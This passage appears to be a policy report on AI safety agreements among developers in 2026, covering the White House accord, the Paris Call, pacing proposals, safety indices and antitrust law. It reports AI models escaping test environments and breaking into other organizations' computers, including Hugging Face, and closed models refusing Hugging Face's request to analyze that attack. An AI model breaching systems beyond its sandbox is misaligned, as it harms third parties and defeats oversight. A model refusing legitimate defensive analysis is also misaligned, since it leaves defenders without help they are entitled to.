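| Frontier Model Forum | Exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and distillation | No outside checks reported | Chinese developers |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Work together on safety; no detailed terms reported | No outside checks reported | All other developers |
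| White House accord | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Each company's own team, outside auditor and board | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Chinese developers |
| Paris Call | Disclose risks, support outside testing "where appropriate," be able to shut models down | National authorities and outside evaluators, with details unsettled | Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Chinese developers |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Build and share open security tools | No outside checks reported | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

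Members of the Frontier Model Forum cooperate in one way that needs no penalties. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the forum to help each other detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. Each company benefits directly, since a customer blocked by one may turn to another. But the arrangement protects members from outsiders and doesn't require any member to handle its own models more carefully. If it works, it will also make distillation harder for laggards, giving them another reason to pool their resources.

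In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. He compared this to aviation, where competitors have long cooperated on safety (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But airlines also answer to a regulator that can ground their planes.

The standards body that the three companies are planning would have a similar weakness. It is modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers and can fine or expel firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA. An AI body without government oversight could adopt the same rules but would have more trouble enforcing them, because a company could leave and keep operating as before.

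### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, both in training and in use. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
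2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The concern about hacking came from actual incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar cases.

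The fourth layer deals with the problem of executives ignoring warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leadership had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have stepped in.

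The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding." As Gan points out, it also has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. If they keep the results private, rivals can't tell who is complying, so a careful company can't be sure that the others are being careful too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start."

Even strict compliance might reduce risk less than expected, because labs in Gan's model offset part of any safety gain by going faster. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they could. In the model's pessimistic baseline, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If labs used the same share for safety research but also followed a common rule on research, it would be about 4%.

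### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. The US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

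The declaration is broader than the White House accord. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. All signatories agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive material, and to share information about serious incidents.

Much of the declaration's wording leaves companies room to decide for themselves. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements." They have also agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, so two companies could find the same danger in their models and make opposite decisions without either violating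 it.

The shutdown promise also binds some signatories less than others, because it covers only operations within a developer's control. Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on its own service, but Mistral can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that customers have already downloaded. The declaration mentions the danger that users may remove the safeguards from such models, but it doesn't commit anyone to a particular remedy.

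The signatories include Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both belong to two catch-up consortia, Amp and the Nemotron coalition. They have now accepted some of the same safety commitments as two leading companies, without any help from their consortia.

### The calls for pacing

Around the time the three leading labs began working together, Amodei published a long argument for slowing the development of advanced AI so that researchers could better understand its dangers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and xAI's Elon Musk supported the idea, but none of the three companies committed to slowing down on its own.

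By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), these offers would apply only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. The companies hadn't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

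Critics say such proposals protect the leading companies. Smaller labs made a related complaint that summer about federal rules for testing AI models, which the government had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not released. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

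Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on the form it takes. Consider a laggard that is six months behind and moves as fast as the leader:

- If nobody may go beyond the leader's present level, the laggard draws level in six months. This rule costs the leader more than it costs the laggard.
- If every company halves its speed, the laggard needs a year to reach the leader's present level. The difference in capability stays the same, but the lag in time doubles.
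- If every company must pay for the same expensive tests, the rule weighs most on small firms. An annual bill of $50 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million.

The objection is therefore strongest against costly requirements that the leaders write by themselves, and weakest against a ceiling on the most capable models. Leaders may well have selfish reasons to support pacing. That possibility is a good reason to give laggards a say in the rules, but it doesn't show that the leaders are wrong about the danger.

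A catch-up consortium could make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, since the leaders could negotiate with one group instead of five companies. But if the group came close to the frontier, it could make agreement harder, because the leaders would require another well-funded developer to agree before they slowed down.

### Are laggards less careful than leaders?

The most detailed current comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger control of AI. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The overall score is a grade average in which an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

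| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

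The three companies at or near the frontier average 2.3 in the index, and the other six average 0.75. The index recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral each publish a full safety framework, which is a company's plan for finding dangers in its models and responding to them. No company does well on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

The index partly measures openness. A company that does careful work in private will score badly, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's survey. Weaker models may also need fewer precautions, at least for now. Even so, the gap is large and appears in every column.

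Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, doesn't know whether the top three do better on safety because they are American or because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest. If money is the main reason, a consortium that made laggards stronger could also make them more careful. xAI's failing grade counts against that explanation, since the company can afford some of the world's largest data centers. If a company's priorities matter more, pooling resources would bring less careful developers closer to the frontier without making them more careful.

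The leading companies have been weakening their own safety commitments. Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its safety policy to pause development if its models crossed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the index, told Krishan that under the newest version, Anthropic would consider such a pause only if competitors did the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges to pause.

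This is some of the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, although the companies may have had other reasons. It also suggests how a catch-up consortium could do harm. When a safety promise depends on what competitors do, the least careful competitor it covers determines how much it binds. If a consortium reached the frontier without a comparable policy, the leaders' conditions for pausing would be harder to meet, even if the consortium never persuaded anyone to cut safety spending. If it adopted a matching policy, the leaders would have one less excuse for not pausing. Both possibilities are inferences from the wording of the pledges, because no group of lagging companies has yet come close enough to the frontier to test them.

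### Could leaders and laggards develop rival standards?

The clearest sign of a split is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on July 27, 2026. Its founders include Cisco, IBM, Hugging Face, Salesforce and Thinking Machines Lab, and its mission is to give defenders open AI tools they can trust and control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not members (Cawley, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026).

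Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Leading closed models refused Hugging Face's requests to analyze the attack because of their safeguards, so it used an open-weight model from Z.ai instead. The alliance's supporters can cite that refusal as a reason defenders might want open-weight models. Opponents can argue that people could carry out similar break-ins with equally capable models whose weights anyone can download. Amodei argues that developers can't update or withdraw such models after releasing them.

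These positions imply different safety standards. The first requires developers to keep the power to restrict or withdraw their models, while the second requires that outsiders be able to inspect, adapt and run the models themselves. A developer can't fully meet both standards with the same model. The positions also fit commercial interests, since leading companies sell access to closed models and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models.

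But the two camps overlap. OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter supporting open-weight AI, though Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Nvidia and xAI belong to the alliance and also signed the White House accord. The joint model that Nvidia and Mistral plan for the Nemotron coalition could be subject to two sets of promises, because Nvidia signed the accord and Mistral signed the Paris Call. But the accord applies to frontier models, so Nvidia could reasonably say that it doesn't cover a weaker joint model.

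Competition between rival standards can make them stricter. In the 1990s, environmental groups helped create a strict certificate for wood from well-managed forests, and the American paper industry set up a more lenient program. Large buyers such as Home Depot began to favor the stricter certificate. The industry program then added independent audits and tougher rules, which Christine Overdevest (2010) attributes to this competition.

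That pressure worked because buyers could see which wood carried which certificate. Governments and large companies buy enough AI to push developers in the same way, but they would need safety results they could compare. The signatories of the Paris Call have promised to publish their results in a common format, while Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have made no such promise under the White House accord.

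## What does competition law allow rivals to share or to agree?

Rivals can usually pool research lawfully in the United States and the European Union, and laggards can do this more easily than leaders because they hold less of the market. Agreements to slow down carry far more legal risk, even if the companies' only motive is safety. Agreements about safety tests, incident reports and precautions fall in between, and companies can make most of them lawful by leaving each member free to set its own prices, budgets and release dates. No court seems to have ruled on an agreement among AI developers to pool research or to slow down, so these conclusions are inferences from statutes and older cases.

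### Joint research under US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, which means that the companies can't defend themselves by showing that the agreement did some good. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court set out the usual order of proof:

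1. Whoever sues has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or holding back better products.
2. The companies can answer that it also helps competition.
3. Whoever sues can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

A consortium of small laggards would often win at the first step of a competition case, because its customers could buy from the leaders instead. If the case went further, the consortium could argue that it gives the leaders a stronger rival. Its side agreements would then get the most attention. Members who build a model together need to protect one another's secrets, but they don't need to agree on the model's price.

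A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its losses, and each participant is liable for the whole amount. Congress feared that this deterred useful joint research, so in 1984 it passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which it extended to joint production in 1993. Courts must now judge such ventures under the rule of reason. Members who notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing owe only the plaintiff's actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. If a consortium had cost its customers $200 million, its members would owe about $200 million instead of $600 million. The government then publishes the members' names and the venture's purpose, so the leading companies would learn about the consortium.

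To qualify for single damages, joint production must also have its main facilities in the United States, and any foreign members must come from countries that treat American companies fairly in similar ventures. Training an experimental model is research, but running a joint model for paying customers looks more like production. Three of Project Tapestry's first four sites were outside the United States, so its research might qualify but a commercial service might not.

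The protection also excludes most agreements that restrict what else members may research. If five lagging companies train a model together, the law protects the joint training, but it generally gives no special protection to a promise to shut down their separate frontier projects. Yet that promise would leave one competitor in place of five, which lowers the risk of disaster in two of the three race models discussed earlier.

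### What replaced the 2000 guidelines?

The 2000 collaboration guidelines included what the law firm Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones." The agencies said they would rarely challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. For effects on research, they looked instead at whether at least three other independent projects could do closely similar work. A consortium of lagging companies would probably have passed both tests in 2026. A joint project between OpenAI and Anthropic might also have passed the research test if Google, Meta and xAI counted as the three others, but the two companies' combined market share would have been well above 20%.

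The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, blamed the withdrawal on "spite and resentment" in the outgoing administration. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into possible new guidance, with comments due by April 24. The law firm Cadwalader suggested AI as a subject for the guidance. The American Action Forum, a think tank, wanted the guidance to address AI, but not in so much detail that it discouraged useful cooperation.

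The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and several antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November. The withdrawal didn't change any statute or court ruling. It probably matters most to small companies, which are less able to pay lawyers to work out where the limits are.

Officials have also changed their view of competition in AI. In January 2025, an FTC staff report (FTC, 2025) warned that cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers could limit other firms' access to computing power and engineers. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said concentration did not seem to be a problem and counted at least five frontier labs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He called it "a blessing" that the labs kept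 overtaking one another. An administration with this view is unlikely to oppose a consortium that wants to overtake the leading labs.

### The EU's 25% limit

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes agreements that limit "technical development." Such an agreement is still lawful if it meets four conditions. It must contribute to technical or economic progress or to better production or distribution, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave enough competition in the market. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions.

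A block exemption saves them much of that work. Under the EU's 2023 regulation on research agreements, competitors can do research together if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign. The exemption lasts as long as the research does. If the members also exploit the results jointly, it continues until seven years after the first sale. A consortium that grew past 25% during that time would keep its exemption.

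| Invented example | Combined share | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Four laggards with 4% each | 16% | Yes |
| Four laggards with 4% each and a firm with 10% | 26% | No |
| Seven laggards with 4% each | 28% | No |
| Two leaders with 30% each | 60% | No |

An agreement above the limit can still be legal, but its members must show that it meets the four conditions. The two leaders would find it especially hard to show that their project left enough competition.

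Members of an exempt agreement must generally have full access to its final results. The Nemotron coalition should meet that condition easily, since anyone will be able to download its joint model. Members can't fix the prices they charge outsiders or stop one another from doing unrelated research, but they can agree not to run competing projects in the same field until the joint one ends. European law is therefore more favorable than American law to a consortium that replaces its members' separate models with a single one.

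### China

China's Anti-Monopoly Law bans competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products. It exempts agreements to improve technology or develop new products, and agreements that serve public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief. Companies seeking these exemptions must also show that the agreement won't seriously restrict competition and that consumers will share in the benefits. A consortium of lagging Chinese companies would have a clear route to the technology exemption. A pact to slow down would have to rely on the public-interest exemption, which doesn't mention AI safety.

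### What counts as a share of the AI market?

Whether a consortium falls within a 25% limit depends on how the market is defined. To calculate market share, the EU's rule starts with the value of the previous year's sales. If the market consisted only of OpenAI, Anthropic and China's six leading AI firms, a consortium of all six Chinese firms would have a share of about 9%, based on Epoch AI's revenue estimates.

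Sales are a poor measure of open-weight models, though, since people can download and run them for free. A developer with 2% of the industry's revenue might account for a third of all downloads. When sales figures aren't available, the EU's rule allows estimates based on other information, including research spending and research capability, and these estimates could differ from both the revenue and download shares.

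The result also depends on which products compete with each other. Chatbots, coding assistants and models that businesses build into their own software have different customers. Cursor could have a small share of all AI sales but a much larger share of coding tool sales.

Whether a group qualifies can also depend on when it signs. Suppose one member has 8% of the market and its partners have 14%, or 22% in total. If that member's sales quadruple in a year while its partners' sales and the total market double, its share rises to 16% and the group's to 30%. The group would qualify under this year's figures but not next year's. These doubts matter less to laggards than to leaders, because laggards tend to be well below the limit when regulators measure market share by revenue.

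### When carmakers held back together

The closest American precedent for an agreement to go slowly is a lawsuit over car pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had researched the controls together since the 1950s and shared their patents without charge. The government alleged that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing and had agreed to install new devices only on dates that suited them all.

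In 1964 the carmakers told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, which meant new cars would need the controls a year earlier. The carmakers then found they could equip their 1966 models with their own systems.

They settled in 1969 without admitting guilt. The consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, barred them from jointly delaying pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on those controls. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case shows only what the government considered illegal.

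Under the alleged mechanism, a carmaker that had to share its inventions gained little by being first, so it had less reason to try. In Gan's model, complete sharing slows capability research for the same reason. Sharing safety research could slow that research too, unless AI companies agree to pay for it jointly or a regulator requires results.

In a similar case half a century later, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in July 2021 for an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The companies had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. They agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and how far a car should go between refills, which assured each of them that the others wouldn't try to do better. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development,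 without the companies also fixing prices or dividing markets.

The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation raised no concern. They could do technical work together, such as standardizing the filler neck of the tank, discussing the quality of the fluid and developing dosing software, but they couldn't agree on how good their products would be.

In both cases, the companies held back a safety measure. An agreement among AI developers to do no more safety testing than the law requires would be very similar. A pacing agreement would instead hold back capabilities. That difference matters morally, but it may not make the agreement lawful.

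### Can safety justify less competition?

American courts leave little room for that defense because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true. It held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defense based on the assumption that "competition itself is unreasonable," because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

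A court could still count some safety benefits. For example, a common test that lets customers compare how safe two models are helps the market work. But pacing is mostly meant to reduce the hazard externality, which falls largely on people who never bought the product. A court that followed *Professional Engineers* would probably not count that benefit.

European law is more flexible. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop making or importing their least efficient models. The agreement removed some of the cheapest machines from the market, but the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

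AI companies would find it harder to make such an estimate. Suppose a three-month delay costs 100 million European customers €50 each, or €5 billion, and a disaster would cost them €5 trillion. The delay would be worthwhile for them if it cut the chance of disaster by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Models such as Gan's predict far larger effects, but they rely on assumptions about risk that nobody can yet check. The companies would also have to show that a shorter delay or a less restrictive rule wouldn't work as well.

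### The exemption debate of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that government mediation would help AI companies coordinate and that they would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for an exemption. Senators had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that year's defense bill at an earlier stage of negotiations (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

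On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an injunction. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged victims are paying subscribers. The plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

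To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, since executives can share an opinion without breaking the law. That may be difficult, because none of the companies that supported slowing down committed to doing so on its own. The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent, so companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to request a waiver.

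Six companies still agreed on safety measures, signing the White House accord eleven days after the lawsuit. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so it avoids the subject with the most antitrust risk. Gan notes that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may still raise antitrust concerns.

The argument for an exemption is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals, but an agreement that might solve this problem could be illegal. Gan adds that a common limit on research needn't work like a price cartel, because at any given level of capability it would leave more computing power for serving customers. But customers would wait longer for better models, and Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether they would gain overall. Gan supports distinguishing pacing and safety standards from agreements on prices or output,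 but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

The Trump administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. FTC chair Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, and he saw the request as an attempt by leading companies to protect themselves from new rivals. The companies had approached Congress and regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse," though it also proposed a structure for safety talks. Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before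 judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected opinions from antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that companies had often used safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition. Another thought that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses. A third preferred direct regulation of frontier models. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts, so the responses illustrate the arguments but don't show how common each view is in the profession.

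The warning about safety standards has a precedent. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, faced competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected the plastic product by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later ruled that the antitrust laws could apply to such conduct. Leading AI companies could use safety rules in the same way, for example by writing a standard that no open-weight model can meet.

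People disagree about the exemption partly because they have different ideas of what it would cover. A waiver for discussing dangerous incidents would be much narrower than permission to slow down together. Congress took the narrow approach in 2015, when it let companies exchange information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability but didn't let them fix prices or exchange information about future competitive plans. A similar law for AI would reduce the legal risk of sharing incident reports, but it wouldn't cover an agreement on release dates.

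### Does the law favor speeding up over slowing down?

On paper, competition law clearly favors joint research over agreements to limit research. The United States limits damages for joint research, but generally not for agreements to do less research. The EU and China exempt many joint projects, and both include limits on technical development among the practices they ban.

| Agreement among competitors | United States | European Union |
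|---|---|---|
| Laggards train a joint model | Rule of reason; single damages after notification | Exempt up to a 25% combined share |
| Leaders train a joint model | The same rules, but a greater risk of losing | Must meet the four conditions |
| Rivals share safety tests and incident reports | Low risk if they leave out commercial plans | Usually lawful on the same terms |
| Rivals require a safety test before release | Rule of reason; depends on who writes and runs the test | Usually lawful if the process is open and the test necessary |
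| Rivals agree to delay releases or cap computing power | High risk, possibly illegal per se | Probably banned unless they can prove the benefits |

These assessments are inferences, and the last row is the least certain because American courts haven't settled how to treat agreements that slow research. Favoring joint research makes sense in ordinary markets, where customers gain from faster progress, but less sense when speed itself endangers people outside the market. In Gan's model, a third evenly matched rival makes a disaster more likely and a common limit on research makes it less likely, yet competition law makes it easier to add such a rival than to agree on such a limit.

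Companies still have lawful ways to slow down without a private agreement. Any of them can do so alone, and they can jointly ask a government for a rule that binds everyone. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when its aim is to hurt competitors. Obeying a mandatory limit on development speed would raise no Section 1 problem.

### What a lawful safety agreement looks like

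In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued that companies can often cooperate on AI safety without breaching competition law by building safeguards into their agreements and consulting regulators early. They also considered OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. That would end competition between two developers, so regulators might well treat it like a merger. Most safety agreements would restrict competition much less.

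The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the exemption debate suggests. The cases point to several features that reduce the risk:

- **The agreement covers precautions, not timing.** "Nobody releases a model until an independent tester has checked it for dangerous hacking skills" is easier to defend than "nobody releases a model before June." Both may cause delay, but under the first rule a company that passes sooner can release sooner.
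- **Members can do more than it requires.** A minimum standard leaves them free to compete on safety. A maximum would repeat what the European carmakers did.
- **Competitors and outsiders help to write the standard.** The vote on plastic conduit shows what can happen when one side controls the process.
- **An independent body handles sensitive information.** An auditor can report that a company passed a test without telling its rivals what the company is about to release.

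Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge their plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favorable reply would make a government lawsuit unlikely, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing.

Informal government support does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it or approved it. President Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore doesn't exempt what the signatories do together. Congress can provide protection by statute. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the government sponsored an agreement among competitors to supply medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave participants a defense against antitrust claims.

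The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could face single rather than triple damages under a 2004 law if it met the law's requirements for openness, balance and due process. A body controlled by three leading companies would probably fail the balance requirement. The law also protects only the organization, so the participating companies could still face triple damages.

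Finally, competition law may limit how a consortium enforces its rules. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for office-supply stores that had expelled a member, the Supreme Court held that expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something companies need to compete. Amp could probably refuse chips to a lab that broke its safety rules, as long as the lab could rent chips elsewhere. If Amp's chips were irreplaceable, the threat of refusal would work much better, but a court would also be more likely to find the refusal illegal.

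## Which terms of an agreement would slow a race instead of speeding it?

An agreement would be more likely to slow a race if members had to pass safety tests to use the shared computers, an outside evaluator could stop a training run, and members that left to escape the rules lost something valuable. An agreement that gives everyone quick access to the pooled resources and leaves safety to each member would speed up the race. No AI consortium has tried the first set of terms, so these conclusions are inferences from formal models and from proposals that mostly haven't been carried out.

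### Who joins and what they share

If a consortium admitted the leaders as full members, there would be fewer rivals, but it would no longer be a catch-up consortium, and competition law would make it hard to form. If it excluded them, its safety rules would bind only the companies that are behind. Letting the leaders sign the safety terms without getting the pooled models would avoid both problems.

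Some of the leaders' employees might welcome that. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Leaders shouldn't write the terms alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Giving lagging companies an equal vote on the tests would answer part of this objection.

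An entry standard makes a group safer but smaller. Requiring members to already have a full safety framework would probably have kept out Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral in mid-2026, and they could then have formed a group with no standard. A one-year deadline for adopting one would be easier to accept, but members that missed it would have to lose access to the pool.

Sharing capability research speeds the race by helping members catch up, but sharing it quickly also gives them less reason to race one another. In Gan's baseline, a one-month head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by 8%, and a six-month head start raises them by 57%. Members that share results every month therefore have little to gain from trying to get ahead of one another. Members should share safety findings with outsiders immediately, because a disaster at another company could hurt members too.

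### Who controls the computers

Making computing time depend on safety tests slows members directly and stops them from gaining speed by skipping the tests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses a two-player race to show that a promise to pause doesn't do this.

Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AI is safe. A disaster costs both players *D*, whoever causes it. If the loser gets none of the prize, then:

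- Going first beats going second when *V* is above *I*/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the AI is safe.
- Deploying is worth the risk only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*.

If *I* = 10, *π* = 80% and *D* = 100, the players start rushing when the prize reaches 12.5, although deploying is a losing gamble until the prize reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region." Raising *D* to 1,000 raises the upper limit to 262.5, but the players still start rushing at 12.5. They would suffer the disaster whether they won or lost, so its size doesn't affect their choice between going first and going second.

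Tan suggests two changes to the payoffs. A developer could post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. By Tan's formula, a deposit of 50 would raise the threshold for rushing from 12.5 to 25. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. Guaranteeing the loser 40% of it would raise the threshold to 62.5, the point at which deployment also becomes worthwhile for the two players together. A consortium could collect deposits from its members, but it could share prizes with the leaders only if they agreed.

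Only demanding tests restrain members. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A consortium could answer that criticism by fixing the thresholds and pass marks before training starts, when members don't yet know which test will delay them.

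The agreement also has to specify who can halt a training run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training after its models broke into Hugging Face. By then the harm had happened. Halting a run earlier requires someone who notices the problem and has the power to act.

Suppose that each of four members has a 50% chance of recognizing a dangerous run and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one, independently of the others:

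| Members needed to halt a run | Dangerous runs halted | Safe runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 34% |
| Two | 69% | 5% |
| Three | 31% | 0.4% |

Requiring two members' votes to halt a training run looks like a reasonable compromise. An outside evaluator should also be able to halt one, because members that all want to catch up may overlook the same warning.

### What outsiders learn and what leavers lose

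Leading companies are more likely to slow down if they can check that the consortium is doing the same. When OpenAI's Sam Altman hinted at a pact among leading companies in September 2026, it was unclear how anyone would monitor the members (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

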